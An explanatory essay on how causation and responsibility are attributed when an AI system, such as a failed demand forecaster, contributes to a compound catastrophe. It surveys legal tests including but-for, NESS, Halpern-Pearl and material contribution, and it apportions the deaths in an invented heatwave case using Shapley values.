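# Attributing responsibility when AI is one contributor to a compound catastrophe

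## What a compound catastrophe is and what "responsible" can mean

A compound catastrophe is a very large harm in which several causes interact and do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The causes may include a war, a pandemic, a natural hazard, a failing power grid or an AI system. Afterwards, victims, courts, accident investigators and legislators may all ask how far the AI, or a company behind it, was responsible, but they often mean different things by "responsible". An investigator may call a software fault a cause of the disaster without saying that anyone deserves blame for it, and a court may order a company to pay without finding that the company was the main cause.

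The company in question may be the developer, which trains the AI model; the deployer, which puts it into a product or service; or the operator, which runs the system or facility that relies on it, such as a hospital or a power grid. One firm can fill all three roles.

### Compound, cascading and accumulating harm

The term "compound event" comes from weather and climate research, where its meaning has shifted. *The growth in compound weather and climate event research* (Brett, White and colleagues, 2025) traces the changes. In 2012 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, applied the term to extreme events that coincide or follow one another, extreme events under conditions that amplify them, and ordinary events that combine into an extreme one. Researchers have since widely accepted a looser definition from 2018, which covers any combination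 of drivers or hazards that contributes to risk. Under this definition, the combination need not be worse than its parts, and Brett and colleagues note that it can be milder.

*Compound risk*, a page on PreventionWeb, the United Nations' disaster-risk site, gives a stricter definition in which the hazards interact and produce "impacts greater than the sum of individual events". Attribution is hard in this sense because the extra harm from the interaction belongs to no single cause, whereas each party could answer for its own portion if the harms merely added up.

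Pakistan in 2022 is a clear example. A spring heatwave, above 50 °C in places, made the country more prone to flooding by drying the soil so that it absorbed less water and by speeding up the melting of glaciers that feed the rivers. The monsoon then brought nearly 190 per cent of normal rain in July and August. The floods affected more than 33 million people and cost over $30 billion. Statistics on compound events are often weaker evidence of interaction than they look. PreventionWeb cites a study in which European floods that coincided with other hazards cost on average 2.8 times as much as floods alone. But when a flood coincides with a windstorm, the total includes the windstorm's own damage, so the ratio alone does not show that the hazards made each other worse.

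In a cascade, one failure sets off the next. Bahmani (2026), in *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises*, follows earlier disaster researchers in reserving the word for events whose secondary crises can become at least as serious as the original one. Comparing 43 such disasters between 1980 and 2025, excluding war, terrorism and sabotage, Bahmani found that severity depended less on the length of the chain than on which critical functions failed along it. Whoever caused the first failure in a cascade has some connection to everything that follows. The causes of a compound catastrophe, by contrast, can start independently. The categories overlap, since a heatwave may knock out a power station and the outage may then make the heat deadlier.

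Accumulation is a slower path to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts it with the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken a society's resilience over the years, until an event it might have survived earlier triggers an unrecoverable collapse. In a thought experiment set in 2040, fabricated content has made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The scenario shows how such a collapse could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

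A collapse of this kind can also be a compound catastrophe if the erosion and the shock multiply each other's effects. But attribution is even harder, because each of the earlier disruptions was small, some may have been lawful, and the people who caused them may have been gone for years when the shock comes.

### Where AI enters

An AI system can start the catastrophic event. For example, a model might help a novice make a biological weapon that causes a pandemic. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

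AI can also worsen an event already under way. In war, the danger may be that people trust the machine too much. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 passengers, after mistaking it for an attacking military aircraft. The ship carried Aegis, a defensive system that tracked and targeted aircraft automatically. Two other warships nearby had identified the airliner correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), their captains did not object because they assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes information they lacked. Aegis was far simpler than current AI, but people can trust a system too much whether or not it is sophisticated. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study military AI as a source of global catastrophe, see a greater danger in AI used in or around nuclear weapons and their command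 systems, where it could make escalation more likely. They consider swarms of autonomous weapons a lesser risk in the near term.

An AI can also fail as a safeguard. Power grids depend on demand forecasts, and a bad forecast on a mild day may cost only money. PreventionWeb describes a scenario, drawn from Australia's heatwaves and fires of 2019–2020, in which smoke and heat keep repair crews from damaged lines while demand for cooling surges, and blackouts last for days. If an AI forecast fails during that week, the grid loses margin it cannot spare.

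Finally, AI can weaken resilience beforehand, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario. People who have learned to distrust every message may ignore a real evacuation order.

An AI system that worsens a crisis, fails as a safeguard or erodes resilience may do little visible harm until something else goes wrong. Its developer can then blame the harm on that other problem.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, separate four senses of the word, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

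Being responsible can mean being a cause of the outcome. For Porter and colleagues, a cause need not be the only one or the most important one to count. Storms and software can be responsible in this sense, as people can.

"Responsible" can mean deserving blame, which requires more than causing the harm. The agent must also have been able to act otherwise and to foresee the consequences, and must have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people owe each other.

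"Responsible" can mean owing compensation, which is a question of law. Porter and colleagues treat this as part of legal liability, a wider category that also includes criminal punishment.

A person can also be responsible for preventing harm. This responsibility comes with a role, such as safety engineer or regulator, before anything has happened, and someone can hold it for a whole career without causing any harm.

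Porter and colleagues hold that being a cause is necessary but not sufficient for blame or legal liability. People who confuse being a cause with being blameworthy or liable tend either to blame everyone who was a cause or to avoid talking about causes for fear of blaming someone. For example, guidance from England's National Health Service advises investigators of patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause".

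Different parties can be responsible in different senses, as a fatal crash in 2018 shows. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while driving itself with a safety driver on board. The causes included engineering failures, which US accident investigators documented, and the driver's conduct. The driver had the task of stepping in, and the company had the task of building and testing the car safely. Porter and colleagues say that the driver was certainly negligent and so deserved some of the blame, but that the human nearest to an accident is often not the most culpable. Nonetheless, only the driver was held criminally liable, after pleading guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the civil wrongs of its employees even if it did nothing wrong itself, so if the driver counted as an employee, a civil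 court could have ordered the company to pay compensation.

### Many hands

The crash had few enough contributors to list. Larger numbers create what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems answerable for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem in 1980 with public officials in mind. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, soon became a standard example from computing. It massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s, contributing to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, bad interface design, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports as contributing factors. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them harmless, that she tended to ignore them. Any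 one of these faults alone might not have killed anyone, and the researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to place the blame on a single person.

Responsibility for a compound catastrophe can be hard to assign for two reasons. Sometimes somebody was at fault but outsiders cannot find out who, and better record-keeping would help. At other times the facts are known, but no individual knew or controlled enough to deserve much blame, even though the group as a whole plainly did something wrong. *The problem of many hands* (Oxford University Press) describes this as a gap between the responsibility of the group and that of its members. Better records cannot close that gap, but a rule set in advance that makes some party answerable might.

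An AI system can be a cause of a catastrophe, and engineers can give it a task, such as forecasting tomorrow's demand, in the sense that a thermostat has one. But the duty to prevent harm remains with people and companies, because only legal persons can have legal duties and debts. Legal persons are humans and bodies, such as companies, that can hold rights and obligations in their own name. Porter and colleagues report that no legal system counts AI systems as legal persons. The law firm Shoosmiths explains that a business using an AI tool in England generally cannot be vicariously liable for what the tool does, because the tool itself cannot be liable. The business can, however, be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the tool negligently.

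The claim that an AI system cannot deserve blame needs a separate justification. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. Other philosophers point to AI systems' lack of consciousness or understanding. These arguments are less secure than the legal one, since philosophers still dispute whether humans choose freely in the relevant sense, but the dominant view is still that AI systems are not moral agents. Companies, by contrast, are legal persons, and most philosophers who write on the question accept that they can also be moral agents.

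### Negligence and strict liability

The victims of a catastrophe usually have no contract with the developer of an AI system, so they need another legal basis for claiming compensation. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published the final version of *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement concludes that existing English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a wholly new regime. Where there is no contract, the Taskforce expects negligence to be the most likely basis for a claim, according to another firm, A&O Shearman.

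A claimant in negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people in the claimant's position, and breached it by doing less than a reasonable person in the same role would have done. The breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must be of a kind that the duty covers. Strict liability does not require carelessness. Under strict product liability, for example, the claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, and the maker pays however careful it was. Both tests require causation, so a developer that can show its system made no difference to the outcome is not liable under either.

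### The heatwave case

A single invented case, made up of ordinary elements, lets us compare different ways of attributing responsibility. Pakistan's 2022 heatwave brought widespread power cuts as demand for cooling rose. For Louisiana, PreventionWeb cites a modelling study of power cuts that coincide with extreme heat after a tropical cyclone. In the study, an overlap on the scale of Hurricane Ida in 2021 occurs about once every 278 years in the climate of 1980–2005, and about once every 16 years by the end of this century on a high-emissions path.

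In the invented case, a heatwave strikes a region whose grid operator relies on an AI system to forecast electricity demand. The forecasting system may fail, the operator may make an error, and either can happen without the other.

| What happens | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Heatwave alone | 20 |
| Heatwave and failure of the AI forecasting system | 60 |
| Heatwave and grid operator's error | 100 |
| Heatwave and both failures | 300 |
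| No heatwave, whatever else fails | 0 |

A real inquiry could observe only one row of the table. If everything goes wrong, officials can count 300 dead, but they have to estimate from models and past heatwaves how many people would have died had the forecast been right or had the grid operator made no error.

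## When one factor among several counts as a cause

The but-for test, the usual legal test for a cause, compares two rows of that table. A factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose everything goes wrong and 300 people die. With a correct forecast, 100 would have died, so the AI system's failure is a but-for cause of 200 deaths. By the same subtraction, the grid operator's error is a but-for cause of 240 deaths and the heatwave of all 300. These figures add up to 740 because many deaths needed two or three of the factors together, and the test counts each of those deaths once for every factor it needed. The test can identify causes, but other methods are needed to measure how much each one contributed.

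A family suing over a single death has a further difficulty, since nobody can say which 200 people a correct forecast would have saved. English civil courts decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, which means a claimant must show that something is more likely than not. If nothing distinguishes one victim from another, a correct forecast would have had a two in three chance of saving any given victim. Judges are wary of relying on statistics alone, but a judge who accepted this figure would have to find causation proved in all 300 cases, including the 100 in which the person would have died anyway. The Supreme Court judge Lord Phillips acknowledged in 2011 that the standard makes some defendants pay for damage they did not cause and lets others avoid liability for damage they did cause. Davison (2026) quoted the passage in *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State for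 Health*, a High Court ruling on Covid-19 deaths in English care homes.

According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects the but-for test to remain workable for many harms from AI. It is difficult to establish what would have happened otherwise when the system's workings are opaque or nobody kept the evidence. Experts can sometimes find out by running the system again with different inputs or safeguards. In the heatwave case, engineers could correct the fault, feed in the same weather data and see what forecast the grid operator should have had. It is harder to establish what the operator would have done with that forecast, which experiments on the software cannot show.

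### Where the but-for test fails

Two fires, started by different people, merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Neither fire is a cause under the but-for test, because the house would have burned without it. Neither person is therefore liable, although each would have been if theirs had been the only fire. American courts met this problem when sparks from railway engines set fire to farmland. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), Minnesota's Supreme Court approved an instruction that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. This instruction gives the right answer for the merged fires, but it doesn't explain how a jury should tell a substantial element from an insubstantial one.

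The but-for test also fails when many contributions add up. Suppose three factories each release 60 tonnes of waste into a river where the fish die at 100 tonnes. If any one factory had released nothing, the total would still have been 120 tonnes, so none of the three is a but-for cause. Unlike each of the fires, no single factory's waste is enough to cause the harm alone.

Climate litigation has this structure on a much larger scale. In *Smith v Fonterra*, a New Zealander sued several large greenhouse gas emitters. According to Garden Court Chambers' *Material contribution*, the claimant argued that contributors should bear causal responsibility even if the harm would have occurred without any particular one of them. In 2024, New Zealand's Supreme Court refused to dismiss the claim before trial, which left the argument undecided.

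The UK Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd v The Financial Conduct Authority and others* (2021), in which insurers resisted claims for business lost in the pandemic closures of 2020. The insurers argued that the government would have ordered the closures even without the few cases of Covid-19 near any one insured business. The judges held that every case before the closures was an equally effective cause of them. They compared the cases to 20 people who push a bus off a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. But the court was interpreting insurance contracts, so its decision does not settle what a claimant in negligence must prove.

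### The NESS test

In 1985 the American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that handles both kinds of case, known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the test, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, which urges Scottish courts to consider adopting the test, traces the idea to the philosopher J. L. Mackie and to Hart and Tony Honoré, who had developed a largely identical test. Fumerton and Kress (2001) report in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars nonetheless thought Wright's version improved on Hart and Honoré's.

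To apply the test to the first of the two fires, an investigator lists the conditions that were present: the first fire, the second fire, a wooden house, dry weather and no fire brigade. The investigator then looks for a subset of these that was enough to burn the house down. The first fire, the wooden house, the dry weather and the missing fire brigade were enough without the second fire. Without the first fire, the other conditions in that subset would not have burned the house down, so the first fire was necessary to the subset and is a cause. The same steps, with the two fires swapped, show that the second is a cause too.

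In the river example, the first two factories' discharges form a sufficient set of 120 tonnes. Without the first factory, the set falls to 60 tonnes, which is not enough to kill the fish, so the first factory is a cause. The other two factories are causes by the same reasoning.

Suppose a fourth factory releases only 5 tonnes. Its discharge isn't necessary to any sufficient set of whole discharges, because two large discharges pass 100 tonnes without it and one large discharge falls short even with it. Wright solves this by letting a set include part of a discharge. All 60 tonnes from the first factory, 35 of the second's 60 and the 5 from the fourth make exactly 100, and without those 5 the set is no longer sufficient. The fourth factory is therefore a cause. By the same method, someone who empties a bucket into the river is also a cause.

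The NESS test has trouble with pre-emption, in which one process cuts off another before it can take effect. Suppose a woman drinks a lethal dose of poison, and a gunman shoots her dead before it works. The poison looks like part of a sufficient set, yet it did not kill her. *Loss of a Chance et al* (Neyers, 2004), a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, pointed out that anyone using NESS must first decide whether two causes overlap, as the fires do, or one pre-empts the other. A defender of the test can reply that a set sufficient for death by poisoning must include the victim being alive when the poison takes effect, and she was not. But that reply requires already knowing that the bullet killed her and the poison did not, which the test was supposed to establish.

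An autopsy can usually show which of several factors caused a death, but the causes of a compound catastrophe may be harder to establish. Suppose a bad AI forecast would have blacked out a city by evening, but a storm brought down the main power line at noon. Engineers would have to reconstruct the afternoon's events before anyone could say whether the forecast caused any of the blackout.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

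The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes within an explicit model. The model consists of variables and equations that show how some variables depend on others. For the fires, let A be 1 if the first fire reaches the house, B be 1 if the second does, and H be 1 if the house burns. The equation is H = max(A, B), so the house burns if either fire arrives. In Halpern's 2015 revision of the definition, a fact or group of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

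1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. With some set of other variables (possibly none) held at their actual values, changing the facts would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

The first fire alone, A = 1, fails the second condition because changing A to 0 leaves H at 1, whether or not we hold B at its actual value of 1. The two fires together pass because changing both A and B to 0 changes H to 0. Since neither fire passes alone, the pair is the cause and each fire is part of it. In the river, changing one factory's discharge to zero leaves 120 tonnes, which is still too much, but changing any two to zero leaves 60, and the fish live. Each pair of factories is therefore a cause, and each factory is part of a cause.

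An earlier version, which Halpern and Pearl published in 2005, counts each fire as a cause by itself. It lets the investigator set other variables to values they did not actually have. If the investigator supposes that there was no second fire, the house burns only if the first fire arrives. Further restrictions prevent the investigator from finding false causes by changing too much. The difference between the versions matters little to a court as long as being part of a cause is enough for liability.

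The definition applies to a model, so its verdict can depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose the model of the poisoning has only three: whether the victim drank the poison, whether the gunman shot her, and whether she died. If either act is enough for death, the equation is the same as for the fires, and the poisoner counts as part of the cause. Now add a variable for whether the poison took effect, which it does only if nobody shoots her first. In fact, it did not take effect. If we hold that variable at its actual value and remove the shot, she lives, so the shot is a cause by itself. Removing the poison changes nothing, so the poisoner no longer counts as part of the cause. The second model is better because it represents what happened in her body. But the definition includes no rule for how much detail a model needs, and in a lawsuit over a failed power grid, each side's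 expert would have a reason to choose a different model.

### Material contribution to damage

For some of these cases, English courts have the doctrine of material contribution to damage. Under it, a defendant whose breach of duty made a more than trivial contribution to a harm can count as a cause of it even if the claimant can't satisfy the but-for test. The Taskforce added a discussion of the doctrine to the final version of its July 2026 statement. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce saw "no reason in principle" why courts could not apply it to harm from AI.

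Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, describe the Taskforce's example. Two waste plants, one with only human workers and one using an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold. The AI does not change the analysis, which is presumably the point of the example.

If each plant's discharge is too small to cross the threshold alone, removing either one prevents the harm, so both plants satisfy the ordinary but-for test. If each is large enough alone, the case is the same as that of the two fires. Mishcon de Reya describe the doctrine as covering contributions that are neither necessary nor sufficient individually. When the threshold is known, that requires at least three contributors, like the factories above. With two plants, the doctrine matters only if one discharge would have been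 enough, or if nobody can establish whether it would have been.

Whether one factor counts as a cause also depends on the other contributors. According to Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the Taskforce's principle applies only where there are several wrongdoers and the damage would not have occurred without their collective conduct. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) words it more loosely, referring to wrongdoers who contribute to a harm that would have occurred in any event. Read literally, this would cover companies that polluted a river that natural runoff was going to poison anyway. Mandagere's version is more plausible because it explains why the wrongdoers should answer for the harm, which would not have occurred if they had all behaved properly.

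The leading English cases involve innocent contributors, whereas Mandagere's account would not count a heatwave among the other contributors because it is not a wrongdoer. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed a lung disease from silica dust. Some came from a machine whose dust the employer could not have prevented, and some from grinders whose extraction equipment the employer had allowed to clog. The employer was liable because the dust from the grinders had contributed to the disease.

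Two medical cases come closer to a natural disaster. As the Lawyers Service Newsletter's *Material contribution* (2025) recounts, the patient in *Bailey v Ministry of Defence* was weak partly because of negligent hospital care and partly because of pancreatitis, which was nobody's fault. In her weakened state she choked on her vomit and suffered brain damage. The judge could not say which cause had weakened her more, but found that each had contributed more than trivially, and she won. The patient in *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* also won. Sepsis from a ruptured appendix had damaged his heart and lungs over about six hours, and negligent delay had let it run for at least two hours and twenty minutes longer than it should have.

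So nature can be the other contributor, at least when it combines with the defendant's breach in a single process. If they are separate possible causes, the claimant loses. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby went blind after doctors gave him too much oxygen, but his condition had four other possible causes, and the oxygen might have played no part.

Material contribution also does not arise if the evidence allows a judge to decide the but-for question either way, as the Court of Appeal held in *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025), a case about the suicide of a psychiatric patient. For example, an elderly woman weakened by two days of extreme heat might die after the AI forecast fails and the power for her air conditioning goes out. If doctors conclude that she would probably have survived with the power on, her family can prove but-for causation. If they conclude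 that she would probably have died anyway, the claim fails. The doctrine helps only if the doctors can't say whether she would have survived, but can say that the loss of cooling added more than trivially to the strain that killed her.

This fits badly with the Taskforce's use of the doctrine. We know the answer to the but-for question in the factory example, because the fish would still have died if any one of the three factories had been absent. On a strict reading of *Zgonec-Rozej*, each factory therefore escapes liability, even though the Taskforce says the doctrine fills this gap. The Court of Appeal had avoided the problem in *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023). *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025), a note on that case in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, reports that the judges left questions about multiple wrongdoers and overdetermined harm for a case that raises them. The Taskforce's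 statement does not bind any court, so until a court decides such a case, a developer whose system was one of several sufficient causes can't be sure whether it is liable.

*Holmes* also illustrates when a contribution might be too small to count. Mr Holmes had developed Parkinson's disease after exposure to a solvent at work. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith imagined a person with 100 units of the relevant nerve cells, in whom the loss of 70 causes the disease. A court would easily find a material contribution if the solvent had destroyed 35 units, but the answer would not be obvious if it had destroyed only one. Even that single unit would count under the NESS test, so requiring a more than trivial contribution can exclude causes that the NESS test includes. Mr Holmes lost because the evidence did not show whether the solvent had destroyed any of his nerve cells.

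The families in the care-home case lost for a similar reason. They argued that government guidance had let infectious people into the homes without isolation, which added to the virus in the air. Davison assumed in their favour that doses of the virus add up, but held that they had to prove that virus traceable to the breach had infected their relatives, which they had conceded they could not do. Because adding to the risk of a harm is not the same as contributing to the harm, someone who showed only that an AI system had made blackouts more likely that summer would also fail.

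### When nobody can tell which defendant did it

Sometimes one of several defendants certainly caused the harm, but nobody can find out which. NESS and Halpern-Pearl cannot settle the question because both require facts that nobody has. Gluckstein's *Causation on trial* makes a similar point about a man shot by one of two hunters: asking whose breach would have to be absent for the harm not to occur does not reveal whose shot hit him.

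The best-known case of this kind is *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters negligently fired shotguns towards a third member of their party and a pellet struck his eye. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof, so that each hunter was liable unless he could show that the pellet was not his, because both had been careless and the innocent victim would otherwise have recovered nothing.

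The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell said she had developed tumours because her mother had taken DES, a drug to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. Around 200 companies had made DES, and Sindell could not identify the one whose pills her mother took. The judges did not apply *Summers*, because the actual maker might not be in court. They held that if the plaintiff sued the makers of a substantial share of the market, each would be liable for a portion of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question.

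The English courts treated asbestos cases differently. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, can appear decades after exposure, and scientists can't determine which employer's asbestos caused it. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords held that a worker need only prove that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk of the disease. Lord Rodger required that it be inherently impossible for the claimant to prove exactly how the injury came about, that the breach put this particular claimant at risk, and that the other possible sources worked in substantially the same way. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords accepted that the other source could be innocent or natural, but limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk.

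Suppose the forecasting service in the heatwave case sends each request to one of three similar AI models from different developers. One model produced the fatal forecast, but the logs that would identify it are gone. If each model has a one-in-three chance of having produced it, the families cannot prove their case against any of the developers on the balance of probabilities.

*Summers* would help the families if all three developers had been careless, for instance by skipping the same test at extreme temperatures, and the families sued all three. It would not help if only one had been careless, because the forecast may have come from a model whose developer did nothing wrong.

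*Sindell* is the closer analogy, since only one company's product reached each victim. But the makers of DES all used the same formula, so a company's share of sales was a fair guide to its share of the harm. Similar AI models can fail at different rates. Suppose the service sends 60 per cent of its requests to the first model, 30 per cent to the second and 10 per cent to the third, and the third fails six times as often as the others. The third model then has a 40 per cent chance of having made the error, the same as the first. A court would therefore need failure rates under the relevant conditions as well as market shares.

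*Fairchild* does not help a claimant who cannot prove causation because a log is missing. In the care-home case, Davison rejected the families' attempt to use it, drawing on a barrister's thought experiment in which a mesothelioma victim has video and scientific monitoring of an entire working life but still cannot prove which exposure caused the cancer. Better records would have helped the care-home families, so their problem was a lack of evidence, and they had to prove their case in the ordinary way. Complete logs would likewise have identified the AI model. Attempts to extend *Fairchild* beyond mesothelioma have almost all failed in any case.

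According to Mandagere, the Taskforce suggests that AI's opacity might make it scientifically impossible to establish the right counterfactual, and that a court might then take a different approach to causation. Engineers can run a saved model again, which nobody can do with a cell that turned cancerous years ago. The argument is therefore stronger for systems that nobody can reproduce, such as a group of AI agents that interacted with one another and with changing data.

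When logs are lost, how courts treat the remaining evidence may matter more than any special test of causation. If a defendant's breach of duty made the claimant's case harder to prove, English judges treat the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. Mandagere gives the example of an application developer that should have recorded certain inputs but did not. In the three-model case, this approach works well against a developer that should have kept its own logs, but less well if the forecasting service should have kept them, because the service's carelessness is no reason to disbelieve the developers.

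### Too many causes

A test broad enough to cover merged fires also counts many other factors as causes. Every but-for cause passes the NESS test, and but-for causes are already too numerous to be of much use by themselves. The grid would not have failed as it did without the engineers who built it, the factory that made the forecasting system's chips, or the population growth that raised demand. NESS also counts contributors without which the harm would still have happened, even one as small as the bucket of waste.

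Weigand (2019), in *The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects to this development in American law. He criticizes both the phrase "substantial factor", which the legal scholar Dan Dobbs dismissed as "not so much a test as an incantation", and the causal sets in the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law. Weigand fears that courts will find causation when the defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause nor sufficient for the harm. This is true of each of the three factories, which suggests that some such conduct should count as a cause. But Weigand is right that a jury told to look for a "substantial factor" could also find a defendant liable that made no difference to anything.

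The usual reply is that finding the causes and selecting among them are separate steps. What happened determines whether the forecast was a cause, but whether it is the cause that matters depends on why someone is asking. A public health agency may reasonably pick the heat while an engineer picks the software. Hart and Honoré observed that people tend to single out deliberate acts and departures from the normal, which is why they don't usually blame a fire on oxygen. Courts select among causes using rules about who owed a duty, which harms the duty covered and whether someone else's later act displaces the defendant's. The Third Restatement also excludes liability for a trivial contribution to an overdetermined harm, so there would be no liability for the bucket.

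Weigand's worry remains, because judges have more discretion in deciding what is trivial, or within the scope of a duty, than in deciding whether a house would have burned anyway. Under the broader tests, the argument that the catastrophe would have happened without its system would be a weaker defence for a developer, which would have to rely more on the later rules about triviality and scope of duty.

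## How much each cause contributed and how much blame it carries

Suppose an inquiry into the heatwave reports that the AI system caused 30 per cent of the deaths. If the effects of the causes simply added up, investigators could check this figure by counting the deaths from each cause. But when causes interact, some deaths result from several causes at once, and the percentage depends on the rule for dividing those deaths among them. Investigators using different defensible rules could attribute anywhere from none to two thirds of the heatwave deaths to the AI failure.

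### Dividing the 300 deaths

We can group the victims by which factors were needed to kill them. The heatwave alone kills 20 people. Adding the AI failure to the heat kills another 40, and adding the operator's error to the heat instead kills another 80. If the 40 and the 80 are different people, these deaths total 140, and the other 160 victims die only because all three factors combine.

By the but-for test, removing the AI failure would have prevented 200 deaths, removing the operator's error 240, and removing the heatwave 300. These figures add up to 740 because the 160 deaths that needed all three factors are counted three times and the 120 that needed two are counted twice.

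The developer's lawyer could instead count only the deaths the AI failure would cause by itself. That number is zero, because a bad forecast in mild weather kills nobody. The operator's error by itself also kills nobody. This rule therefore assigns only the 20 deaths the heatwave would cause by itself and leaves the other 280 unassigned.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. Applied to a catastrophe, it divides the deaths among the contributing factors, counting each death exactly once. Each factor's share is the number of deaths it adds when it arrives, averaged over every order in which the factors could arrive.

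| Order of arrival | Added by AI failure | Added by operator's error | Added by heatwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwave, AI failure, operator's error | 40 | 240 | 20 |
| Heatwave, operator's error, AI failure | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| AI failure, heatwave, operator's error | 0 | 240 | 60 |
| Operator's error, heatwave, AI failure | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| AI failure, operator's error, heatwave | 0 | 0 | 300 |
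| Operator's error, AI failure, heatwave | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **73.3** | **93.3** | **133.3** |

The AI failure's share is 73.3 deaths, or 24 per cent. Dividing each group of deaths equally among the factors required to cause them gives the same number. The AI failure gets half of the 40 deaths that required both it and the heat, and a third of the 160 that required all three factors.

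### Who is on the list

If we treat the heatwave as background, the count starts at 20 deaths and only the 280 extra deaths need dividing. The AI failure adds 40 deaths if it comes first and 200 if it comes second, an average of 120. The operator's error adds 80 if it comes first and 240 if it comes second, an average of 160. The AI failure's share rises from 24 per cent of all the deaths to 43 per cent of the extra ones, although the software did nothing different. Its share of the 40 deaths that need only the heat and the AI failure is no longer split with the heat. The 160 deaths that need all three causes are now split two ways instead of three.

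The right list of causes depends on its purpose. A health ministry that wants to know how dangerous heatwaves are should include the heat. A court deciding who pays has a good reason to leave it out, because a heatwave can't pay and the families would bear any share assigned to it. Developers facing a claim would prefer the list that includes the heat.

Splitting a company in two also changes the result. Suppose the forecast failed only because the developer's model had a fault and the deployer had switched off the check that would have caught it. With the heat as background, the Shapley shares for the three contributors are 73.3 deaths each for the developer and the deployer and 133.3 for the operator. The two AI firms together now carry 146.7 deaths instead of 120, and the operator's share falls by nearly 27 because the AI business is divided between two firms.

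A court might also object that the failures happened in one particular order. If the forecast failed first, the AI failure added 40 deaths and the operator's error added 240. If the operator erred first, the AI failure added 200 and the operator's error added 80. The advantage of averaging the two is that neither party's share depends on which failure happened first. In 2016 Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to lawsuits in which the damage each wrongdoer does depends on what earlier ones did. Friedenberg and Halpern report in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) that Ferey and Dehez argued the results are reasonable and fit some earlier case law and legal writing. That is evidence that the method suits some legal disputes, but a court would still have to decide which parties to include.

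### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* proposes a different measure, based on how close a factor came to being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this factor alone. The factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), or zero if it wasn't a cause.

Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, changing any one of the six votes changes the result, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has degree 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Each of the merged fires from the previous section has degree 1/2, because taking away the other fire makes it decisive. Each of the three factories on the river also has degree 1/2.

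These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of the harm. If six voters each have degree 1, their degrees add up to 6. The heat, the forecast and the operator likewise each have degree 1 for the 160 deaths that needed all three. A court would need a further rule to divide damages with these numbers. They are more useful in engineering, where Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to measure fault tolerance, because a component with degree 1 for a failure has no backup.

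The measure also depends little on the size of each contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first voter may split those votes between the candidates, the second voter's degree of responsibility is still 1/2. The same problem arises in the factory case if a model allows factories to release part of their waste. Two of the large discharges must change before the small factory's 5 tonnes determine whether the fish die, so its degree of responsibility is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for a factory that released twelve times as much.

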